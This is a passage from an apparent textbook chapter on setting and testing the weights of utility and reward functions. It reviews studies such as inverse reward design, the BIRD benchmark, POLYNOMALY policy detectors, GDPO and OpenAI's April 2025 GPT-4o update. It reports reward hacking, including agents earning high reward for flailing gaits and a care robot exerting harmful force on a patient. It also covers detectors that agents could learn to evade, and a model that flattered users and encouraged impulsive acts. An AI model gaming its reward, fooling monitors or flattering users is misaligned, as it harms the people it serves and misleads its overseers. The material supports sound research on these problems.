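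Dawes could also compare the predictions with ratings that professors gave later. The designer cannot check the value of C against later observations in this way, because C represents what people want.

### Written weights and actual influence

An attribute with a small weight may dominate the ranking while one with a large weight has little effect, because an attribute's influence also depends on how much it varies and whether it varies together with the others. William Becker and co-authors examine this mismatch between weight and influence in *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators* (2017), which covers indices that rank countries or institutions by a weighted sum of measures.

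Suppose a utility function gives equal weight to travel time, distance and noise, which all have the same spread. Time and distance have a correlation of 0.9, and noise is uncorrelated with both. One measure of an attribute's influence is its squared correlation with the total score, which is 0.75 for both time and distance but only 0.21 for noise. The designer would have to raise the weight on noise by 90% to give it as much influence as either of the other two.

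That correction may be right for an index meant to treat three topics equally, but it would usually be a mistake for a utility function. The van would then give up 90% more time to spare a home from noise, merely because long trips also take longer. If the operator's exchange rates are right, they should stay as they are.

Influence is still worth measuring because it shows which weights a test has checked. If every road in a test has nearly the same collision risk, C has almost no influence on the van's choices there, so a perfect result is no evidence that C is right.

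### Weight tests in recent practice

Some recent papers report what happens when researchers change the weights in their own reward functions. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment for language-model agents that build predictive models from tables of data. Its reward weights predictive performance at 0.55, planning at 0.15, and the quality of the code and working process at 0.30. The researchers fixed these weights before comparing ways of organising the agents' work.

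They then repeated part of the experiment with 15 sets of weights, including equal weights, single-component rewards and a version that swapped the weights on performance and code. Each set had 120 runs. The agents' average score on hidden test data was 0.521 with the original weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Swapping the two weights changed the average by 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.049.

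Tsymbalov and colleagues also rescored 3,360 stored runs with the different weights, which isolates the effect on measurement because the agents' behaviour stays the same. Within each task, the average rank correlation between the reward for the working process and the final test score was 0.18 with the original weights and 0.13 after the swap. Across all the sets it ranged from 0.05 to 0.24. With either set of weights, agents told to maximise their reward earned slightly more of it but scored lower on the hidden test.

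The researchers don't claim that their weights are the best or that every ranking would stay the same however the weights changed. The test is also mild, because the agents were existing language models that received feedback during a task. The weights could affect a model's behaviour more if it were trained on each version of the reward.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained models with different reward weights. Their system reconstructs a text from a language model's internal activity as the model reads it. The reward combines scores for the gist, for details and for matching names and numbers. Training uses pairs of better and worse reconstructions chosen by the reward, so the researchers first compared 14 versions of the reward by how often they chose the same pairs. This is a quick way to find versions that would make little difference. They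 then trained models on seven of them, including the five below.

| Weights on gist, details, names and numbers | Gist score | Detail score | Match of names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.400 | 0.241 |

Raising the weight on names and numbers from 0.30 to 0.70 improved their match by 0.013 and lowered the gist score by 0.023, though differences this small could partly be due to chance. The gap between weight and influence is clearer in the first two rows, where training only on gist gave a better detail score than training only on details.

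### Treating the written function as evidence

Instead of asking how wrong a weight can be, a designer can build an agent that expects its weights to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward function as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer tends to write a function that produces good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. In symbols,

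P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true utility of the resulting behaviour),

where the behaviour is what the written weights produce in the design environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights.

The van can apply this to the C of 1 million, which the designer wrote when the only routes were A and the old 28-minute road with 5 collisions per million trips. Suppose the true C is equally likely to be 100,000, 1 million or 10 million, and the designer could write either a weight that sends the van along A or one that sends it along the old road. The calculation below sets β to 1 per minute.

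| True C | Advantage of A over the old road | Chance of writing a weight that selects A | Probability of this C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −1.6 minutes | 17% | 8% |
| 1 million | 2 minutes | 88% | 43% |
| 10 million | 38 minutes | 100% | 49% |

The van assigns slightly more probability to 10 million than to the 1 million the designer wrote. Both values lead to route A on the original roads, so the designer had no reason to notice the difference. When route B opens, the van can detect that its instructions don't determine whether to take it.

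The agent then needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. Maximising average utility ignores how uncertain the weights are, because it is the same as using their averages, here a C of 5.3 million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of plausible weights and planned for the worst of them.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point. If the van measures utility relative to route A, then A always scores 0 and B scores −14 in its worst case, so the van takes A. If it measures utility relative to B, then B always scores 0 and A scores −5.8 in its worst case, so the van takes B. The researchers tried several reference points, including the agent's starting position. The average behaviour in the design environment worked best in their preliminary tests, though they expect this to vary between tasks. Minimax regret, which selects A here, avoids having to choose a reference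 point by comparing each option with the best one under the same weights.

The main experiment used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass, and writes a reward for a map with only those two kinds of ground. The test map also contains 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot crossed the lava.

A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. One that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, because any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the first map. The method also helped when lava gave the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on another. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector, but it still avoided the lava if the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements.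 Both this robot and the literal one did worse if a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design had the harder task of finding a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, while also working out how uncertain those weights were.

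The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, which could include a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. A designer could also use the uncertainty to choose new test environments. The method assumes that some weighted sum of the robot's measurements comes close to the true reward, and it has to solve many planning problems to estimate the probabilities. It also assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, which the researchers did not check against real designers.

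### Designing for one environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same kind of inference to make weights easier to set. People write a separate reward function for each environment, and an algorithm looks for true weights that would explain all of them. Each function only has to produce the right behaviour in its own environment. For the van, one set of roads might show that C is above 500,000 and another that it is below 18 million.

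The researchers compared designing weights for one environment at a time with the usual approach of adjusting one function until it works in every environment. Thirty people set weights for paths across grids, and 60 set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time, and the resulting weights led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

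In further studies on grids, the advantage disappeared under some conditions. The new method did best when each grid contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy under either approach, and with all five, each grid was as complicated as the whole problem. The new method clearly saved time only with five grids, not with three, seven or nine, although its regret remained lower.

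The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked for weights that would produce it. The studies are therefore evidence that people can translate a known preference into weights more easily this way, but they didn't test whether people know which path they want.

### Priority orders and hard limits

Designers can avoid setting some weights by giving the agent a fixed order of priorities. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, tested such an order on a simulated delivery robot. The robot's first priority was to avoid ground it could not cross, such as high kerbs, and its second was to keep off lawns.

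The method leaves the robot's trained policy unchanged and adjusts the paths it proposes. Each adjustment moves a path away from lawns but cancels any part of the change that would take it onto ground that is harder to cross. This protection is approximate because it relies on the local slope of each cost function. The robot then discards every path that is clearly worse than the best one on the first priority, applies the second priority to those that remain, and only then considers progress towards the destination.

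The researchers compared this with weighted sums on 60 routes, repeating each test three times. They used the three weighted-sum settings that did best out of 12 in a preliminary test.

| Method | Successful trips out of 60 | Distance on lawn per trip | Trips without lawn | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 17.3 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sums | 49.7 to 51.0 | 6.34 to 6.84 m | 22.3 to 23.0 | 27.4 to 27.7 m |
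| Priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 49.3 | 36.9 m |

Jia and How attribute the difference to the routes' varying lengths. A long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the priorities in order on one trip may not do so on another.

When the costs stayed on a similar scale, a good weighted sum did as well as the priority order. In tests with a robot arm handling household objects, the priority order succeeded 81% of the time and the weighted sum 78%, a difference within the variation between repeats. But the weighted sum was harder to tune. In a task where an arm had to pass between six posts by a requested route, it reached 100% success only with a weight of 1 on avoiding contact. Success was 45% at 0.01 and 90% at 10 and above, and at large weights the arm stopped following the requested route. The priority method also has a number to set, but any value from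 0.1 to 1,000 gave full success.

A small example with three priorities shows how abruptly a change in weights can cause failures. With a weight of 30 on avoiding walls and 3 on avoiding lawns, the path chosen by the weighted sum never hit a wall. With the lawn weight raised to 10, it hit a wall in 189 of 200 trials.

A priority order still needs validation, because someone has to decide which objective comes first and how to measure each one. The delivery robot drove about 9 metres further per trip, and its operator may not think staying off the grass is worth the extra distance. In three of the 180 trips, the robot followed low-cost ground into a dead end because the costs covered only its immediate surroundings.

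Hard limits need to be tested separately from the weights. In *GRACE-DS*, serious violations such as using hidden test answers reduce the reward for a step to zero, whatever the weights. Tsymbalov and colleagues did not vary the definitions of these violations in their weight tests, because doing so would have changed which runs counted as valid, so robustness to different weights is not evidence that the limits are right.

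The tolerances in a priority order can also hide a trade-off. Suppose the van puts collisions first, keeping every route within 0.5 collisions per million trips of the safest one, then picks the fastest that remains. With only A and B available, it takes A. If an 84-minute detour opens with 0.2 collisions per million trips, A no longer qualifies and the van takes the detour. This adds 54 minutes per trip to prevent 0.8 collisions per million trips, or 67.5 million minutes per collision prevented, nearly seven times what the operator would accept.

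## Testing a utility function by running the agent

Most designers test a utility function by running an agent on it. They write the function, train the agent or let it plan, watch what it does, adjust the weights and start again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The autonomous-driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

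Running the agent can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for on paper. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the optimiser and the test conditions, so a good or bad result may have little to do with the weights.

### A wrong function or a weak optimiser

When an agent behaves badly, the designer has to decide whether to change the utility function or the optimiser. One way to decide is to write down a behaviour that people clearly prefer, then score it and the observed behaviour under the same function. If the preferred behaviour scores higher, the optimiser failed to find it. If the observed behaviour scores at least as high, the function is wrong. Andrew Ng, in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to any system that searches for the output with the highest score.

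Suppose the van chooses its own speed, people prefer 50 km/h, and the designer has set C at 1 million minutes.

| Observed speed | Score of observed speed | Score of 50 km/h | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | −30.5 | −25 | Optimiser |
| 70 km/h | −21 | −25 | Utility function |

A van that drives at 40 km/h has a weak optimiser, but its utility function is also wrong. The van will drive at 70 km/h once engineers repair the optimiser, so the designer has to repeat the comparison after every repair.

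When outcomes depend on chance, the designer should compare average scores instead of single runs. Suppose C is at its correct value of 10 million but a planning error sends the van along route B. An uneventful trip scores −24 on route B and −30 on route A, so a designer who compared two such trips would wrongly blame the utility function. The expected utilities are −54 for route B and −40 for route A, so the function ranks the routes correctly and the fault is in the planner.

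Ng's lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning* adds the simulator as a third possible source of error. In its example, a helicopter controller learns in simulation to minimise the squared distance from a desired position, then flies much worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the problem is in the simulator. Otherwise, the designer compares the cost of the pilot's flying with the cost of the controller's. If the pilot's cost is lower, the learning algorithm has failed to minimise the cost function. If it is the same or higher, the cost function is wrong, because it doesn't favour the better flying.

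### Trial and error in a grid world

Booth and colleagues studied trial-and-error reward design in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world where an agent has to drink before it can eat. The four weights are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The true objective is again the number of steps without hunger, out of 200 per episode.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. They ranked the functions by the total time agents spent without hunger during training, then changed a setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. The rankings were barely correlated, with a Kendall's tau-b between 0.04 and 0.12. When the researchers tested 107 functions with four different algorithms, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25.

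One function looked excellent with one algorithm and useless with another. In a repeat with 30 agents per algorithm, agents using the first algorithm averaged between 19 and 37 steps without hunger per episode, and those using the second averaged at most 12 (90% bounds). The measure covers all of training, so it penalises functions that agents learn from slowly, even if the agents would eventually behave well.

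Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the weights, the algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average. The researchers checked each final function by calculating the best policy under it and comparing that policy's performance with the best achievable.

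Of the 30 functions, 25 worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 of those also worked when they were in opposite corners. So 16 participants (53%) failed to specify the task correctly, and 11 of their functions would have passed a test that used only neighbouring corners.

The researchers also looked for functions fitted too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy arrangement, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a function that beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The 68% is weak evidence about how many participants made a poor choice overall, because the threshold was only 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or 4 per episode, and the final choice might still have been better with the other two algorithms. Some differences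 were large, though. With one of the algorithms, a function that one participant rejected gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the one they submitted gave 0.2.

The participants' comments help explain the invalid functions. Most participants (83%) set the weights by judging how good each state was in itself. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These weights seem reasonable as ratings of the four states, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. Its best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 repeatedly, because walking to the food risks several steps at −1. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

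The study covers one small world with a known true objective, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The functions that practitioners compared in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* came from the same participants.

### Choosing test scenarios

A designer can prepare test cases where people already agree on the right choice. For the van, each case can be a pair of roads, one safer and one faster. In the table, the safer road always prevents one collision per million trips, and the right choice follows from the operator's C of 10 million.

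| Extra minutes on the safer road | Right choice | C = 1 million | C = 5 million | C = 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safer | Faster | Safer | Safer |
| 8 | Safer | Faster | Faster | Safer |
| 12 | Faster | Faster | Faster | Safer |
| 40 | Faster | Faster | Faster | Faster |

If a van's optimiser works and it makes all four choices correctly, its C must be between 8 and 12 million. The two middle cases alone establish this range. Adding a hundred more cases like the first or last would increase the number of tests passed without narrowing it.

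Hand-made test cases cover only the situations their designer thought of, but a search program can look for others. In *Evolutionary Testing of Autonomous Software Agents* (2009), Nguyen and colleagues used evolutionary optimisation to generate demanding test cases. Such a search runs the agent in a set of scenarios, keeps the ones where the agent did worst, alters and combines them, and repeats.

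The search needs a measure of bad performance, and the agent's own utility function is a poor choice. The van scores very low on a road blocked by snow whatever the value of C, so a search for low scores would find difficult roads rather than wrong weights. A separate measure, such as the number of collisions or the operator's ratings, can reveal cases in which the van scores well but people are worse off.

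### Choosing the most informative environment

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, choose test environments by how much they would reveal about the true weights. Like inverse reward design, their method treats the written function as evidence about the true one. It keeps a sample of plausible weights and considers many possible environments. For each environment M, it calculates

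information gain = H(w) − expected H(w after the designer's answer in M),

where w is the true weights and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The designer receives the environment with the largest gain, revises the function so that the agent behaves well there, and the method updates its sample.

Suppose C is equally likely to be 1, 2, 5 or 10 million minutes, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the designer's answer shows only which of two roads the van should take, the information gained depends on how many of the four values favor each road.

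| Break-even C of the two roads | Values that favour the faster road | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | None | 0 bits |
| 3 million | 1 and 2 million | 1 bit |
| 7 million | 1, 2 and 5 million | 0.81 bits |

The method would ask about the second pair first. Whatever the answer, two of the four values remain, and another question can separate them.

He and Dragan tested the method in a driving simulation where a car has to reach the leftmost lane without hitting other cars or traffic cones. Its reward is a weighted sum of six attributes, including speed, distance from other cars and control effort. They compared the method with picking environments at random and with picking the most difficult ones, where obstacles and other cars were closest. With simulated designers and a known true reward, their method led to less regret in new environments than either alternative. Some of the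 most useful environments seemed easy, including one where the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design functions over four rounds with each of the three approaches. This time the true reward wasn't known, so they counted seven kinds of violation, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Functions designed with the informative environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged that these environments exposed worse behaviour than the difficult ones did.

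He and Dragan object to searching directly for environments that cause rule violations, even if violations are the measure of success, because such rules miss many faults. Tailgating breaks none of the seven rules, and in several of the cases the experts found most revealing, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any. Rules can also forbid the right behaviour, such as braking hard when there is an accident ahead.

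The method requires solving a planning problem for every sampled set of weights in every candidate environment. It also needs a range of environments broad enough to include the situations the agent will meet in use. If the designer adds an attribute after seeing a failure, the method has to recalculate its estimates from all the earlier answers.

### Automating the loop

Language models can now do much of the designer's part of the loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing methods that use language models this way. Each simulated task comes with a reference reward, which the researchers hide from the model that writes new reward functions. The table explains the six methods they compared.

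| Method | How it improves its functions | What guides its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best function from each round | Reference reward or success rate |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of earlier functions | Reference reward or success rate |
| REvolve | Recombines functions from several populations | Reference reward or success rate |
| R* | Swaps terms between functions and refits their numbers | Reference reward or success rate |
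| CARD | Revises one function per round | No ranking, but feedback on results |
| RDA | Keeps the best function and continues from the best agent | A model's judgement of video frames |

In most of the methods, the model wrote eight functions in each of five rounds, and the researchers trained an agent on each function. CARD trained only four agents per search. The 21 tasks included moving objects with a robot arm, assisting a patient and controlling a humanoid robot. REvolve did best overall, falling behind RDA only on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest.

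Functions that look reasonable can produce very different agents. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight functions passed the automatic checks for valid code. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. Only four clearly helped: giving the model a history of four turns, summarising its feedback, judging functions by task success, and keeping the version of each agent that scored highest on its own reward during training. With 30 comparisons, one or two could appear to have an effect by chance. Two new methods built from simple choices then ranked first and second, even when the seven tasks used to develop them were excluded.

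As the agents improved, the functions did not generally converge on the reference reward. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best function and the reference for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of the 40 method-task combinations and rose significantly in 10. Functions closer to the reference didn't produce noticeably better agents either. A rising test score is therefore poor evidence that the weights are approaching those of a known reference function.

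### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of the trained agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the agent completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. Their completion ratings agreed with the benchmark scores much better on some tasks than on others.

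| Tasks | Correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 0.78 |
| Controlling simple simulated bodies | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 0.36 |
| Walking and crawling with a humanoid | 0.26 |

Of the 67 walking and crawling policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. This confirms that the problem is in the reference reward, which also gives high values to strange movements that no learning algorithm produced.

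An unnatural gait, such as hopping backwards, may be acceptable if the designer only wants the robot to cross a room. But a care robot in the same study scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward already included terms for contact force, so the fault was not simply a missing attribute. The penalty for a brief burst of force may have been too small relative to the total reward over 1,000 steps.

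The same policy did badly on a separate reward, supplied with the task, that represented patients' preferences. Designers need measures like this that they don't use to train the agent or choose between functions. For the van, they could count how often it brakes suddenly, record complaints from residents and ask the operator to rate a sample of trips. If they then adjust the weights until complaints fall, complaints have become part of the objective, and the next test needs another independent measure.

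Testing on new tasks doesn't solve this problem if the measure stays the same. The researchers left out the tasks they had used to develop their two new methods and showed that the gains weren't limited to those tasks. But they still ranked the methods by benchmark scores, so this test could not detect a gait that the scores wrongly reward.

People and models that judge videos can miss important outcomes too. Videos don't show contact force, and in some clips the camera angle hid the relevant part of the scene. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark by about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of that gap may come from faults in the benchmark. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving such judges the measurements they need, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed.

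The human study is small, and both raters were authors who knew its purpose. They agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The humanoid result is more reliable than these correlations suggest, because 70 of the humanoid's 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

### Detecting aberrant policies

Measuring the true reward for every new agent may be too slow or expensive. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed POLYNOMALY, a test of whether a program can recognise a problematic policy by comparing it with a trusted one. People have checked the trusted policy and found it acceptable, though it need not be the best available.

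The researchers used policies from their traffic and epidemic simulations. One of them had labelled these policies acceptable or problematic, and they left out unclear cases. Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measure the difference with one of two standard formulas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and then take either the average or the range of the results. The higher this value, the more suspicious the policy.

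The table shows the percentage of all pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy in which each detector gives the problematic policy the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Source of policies | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
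| Motorway merge, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one set, and the best detector for one set could be little better than guessing on another, so a designer with a new system wouldn't know which detector to trust. The sets are also small. The first contains only 21 pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, so getting one more pair right would raise a detector's score by almost 5 percentage points.

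Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of problematic policies that a detector flags with the share of flagged policies that are problematic. None of the three detectors scored above 0.824 on the first set. A program that flagged all ten policies would also score 0.824, because seven of them are problematic.

A more basic limitation of these detectors is that they measure difference rather than harm. If the trusted van drives at 50 km/h, vans that drive at 30 and 70 both differ from it by 20 km/h, but with the true C of 10 million, the slower van loses the equivalent of 8 minutes per trip and the faster one loses 23. A van that found a better route would also look suspicious. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the policy, but the designer needs another measure to decide whether it is worse.

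Designers might want to train an agent to avoid setting off the detector. Pan and colleagues warn that the agent would then be optimising against the detector, which would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

### Repeating the tests

A test result applies only to the agent that was tested, as the van with the speed limiter showed. Behaviour can change suddenly as capability increases, so designers should retest after any increase, even if weaker agents have repeatedly done well. They should also retest after replacing the learning algorithm, as the results from Hungry-Thirsty show.

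The designer should keep the old test cases, since a new agent may fail one that its predecessor passed. But a search for failures has to start over, because the earlier search targeted the old agent's weaknesses. The trusted policy may also need replacing, because as agents improve they will differ from it more often for good reasons, which makes false alarms more likely.

Stronger methods of designing reward functions may also need more human checks. BIRD hypothesizes, but does not test, that the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour will widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

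## Checking the trade-offs of language-model agents

A language-model agent has no written utility function at run time, so its developers apply their weights during training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the developers score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety, format and length. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behavior. Developers usually combine the signals into a single number, so very different answers can receive the same score. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

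Designers can check the weights they used in training or the trade-offs that the trained model makes. These trade-offs may not match the weights, partly because the training algorithm can change how much a weight matters.

### How normalisation can cancel a weight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, adds up the weighted rewards of each answer, and converts each total r into a learning signal:

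A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In a group of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1 give values of A of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that an answer earning two rewards should produce a stronger signal than an answer earning one.

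They propose normalising each reward separately and applying the weights afterwards:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A final step rescales the signals across the whole batch of prompts without changing their relative sizes. The method is called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and good format a weight of 0.1, and an answer either earns each reward or doesn't. The table shows the signals for four pairs of answers before GDPO's final step.

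| Better answer | Other answer | Gap in weighted total | GRPO signal | GDPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and well formatted | Neither | 1.1 | ±0.71 | ±0.78 |
| Correct only | Neither | 1.0 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| Correct only | Well formatted only | 0.9 | ±0.71 | ±0.64 |
| Well formatted only | Neither | 0.1 | ±0.71 | ±0.07 |

In the last row, GRPO encourages good format as strongly as it encourages correctness in the second row, although the designer gave format a tenth of the weight. The same thing happens in larger groups whenever all the answers tie on correctness, because only format then separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels format's weight. Hard questions that the model always gets wrong therefore train it on format at full strength.

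The mismatch between weight and influence also arises with language-model agents. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, notes that a reward can dominate the learning signal if it varies a lot between answers.

GDPO has its own weakness, because its weights apply to rewards measured in standard deviations instead of raw amounts. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each of two questions. If 8 answers to the first question are correct, the correctness signals of a right and a wrong answer differ by 1.9. If only 1 answer to the second is correct, they differ by 4.0. If format varies equally in both groups, correctness counts about twice as much relative to format on the second, harder question. The original problem also remains within each reward. On a correctness scale from −3 to 3, two answers that score 2.9 and 3 produce the same signals as two that score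 −3 and 3.

One of the paper's examples is less convincing than it looks. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. With equal weights, their totals tie, so GRPO gives no signal. GDPO's signals for the two rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero signals here, but that is true only of each reward separately.

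### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three kinds of task. In the first, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With GDPO, the larger model's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher and its rate of correct format 0.6 points higher. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a simpler change that also preserves the gap between two totals. With this change, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never produced the correct format.

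For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). The table gives the results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy: before training, GRPO, GDPO | Answers over the limit: before training, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
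| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO made a better trade-off than GRPO, but both algorithms gave up some accuracy for shorter answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong for accuracy alone. In programming, with a third reward for code that runs without errors, code from the two algorithms passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs.

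The most useful experiment for a designer varied the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm, and did not consistently increase it. Only lowering the weight to 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model learns it first almost regardless of the weight. A trained model therefore may not reflect a weight even when the learning signal preserves it.

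Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long answers, as a designer would expect. This changes the utility function itself by treating brevity and correctness as complements. A short wrong answer now gets no reward, which is reasonable if nobody values brevity in a wrong answer.

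The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the weight test used only one model. Other researchers have adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to keep the contributions of different rewards distinct. This adoption is weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

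On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Partly because of a change in the balance of rewards, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

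OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with the update's other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting flattery. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

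Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately and then combines them, which can go wrong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. Two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3, score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. Either one alone adds 0.12 to the flattering answer's relative score, so the candid answer still scores higher overall. Together they add 0.24, so the flattering answer scores higher, even though the weight on the primary signal is unchanged.

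The model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. No test required for release measured flattery, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the other results.

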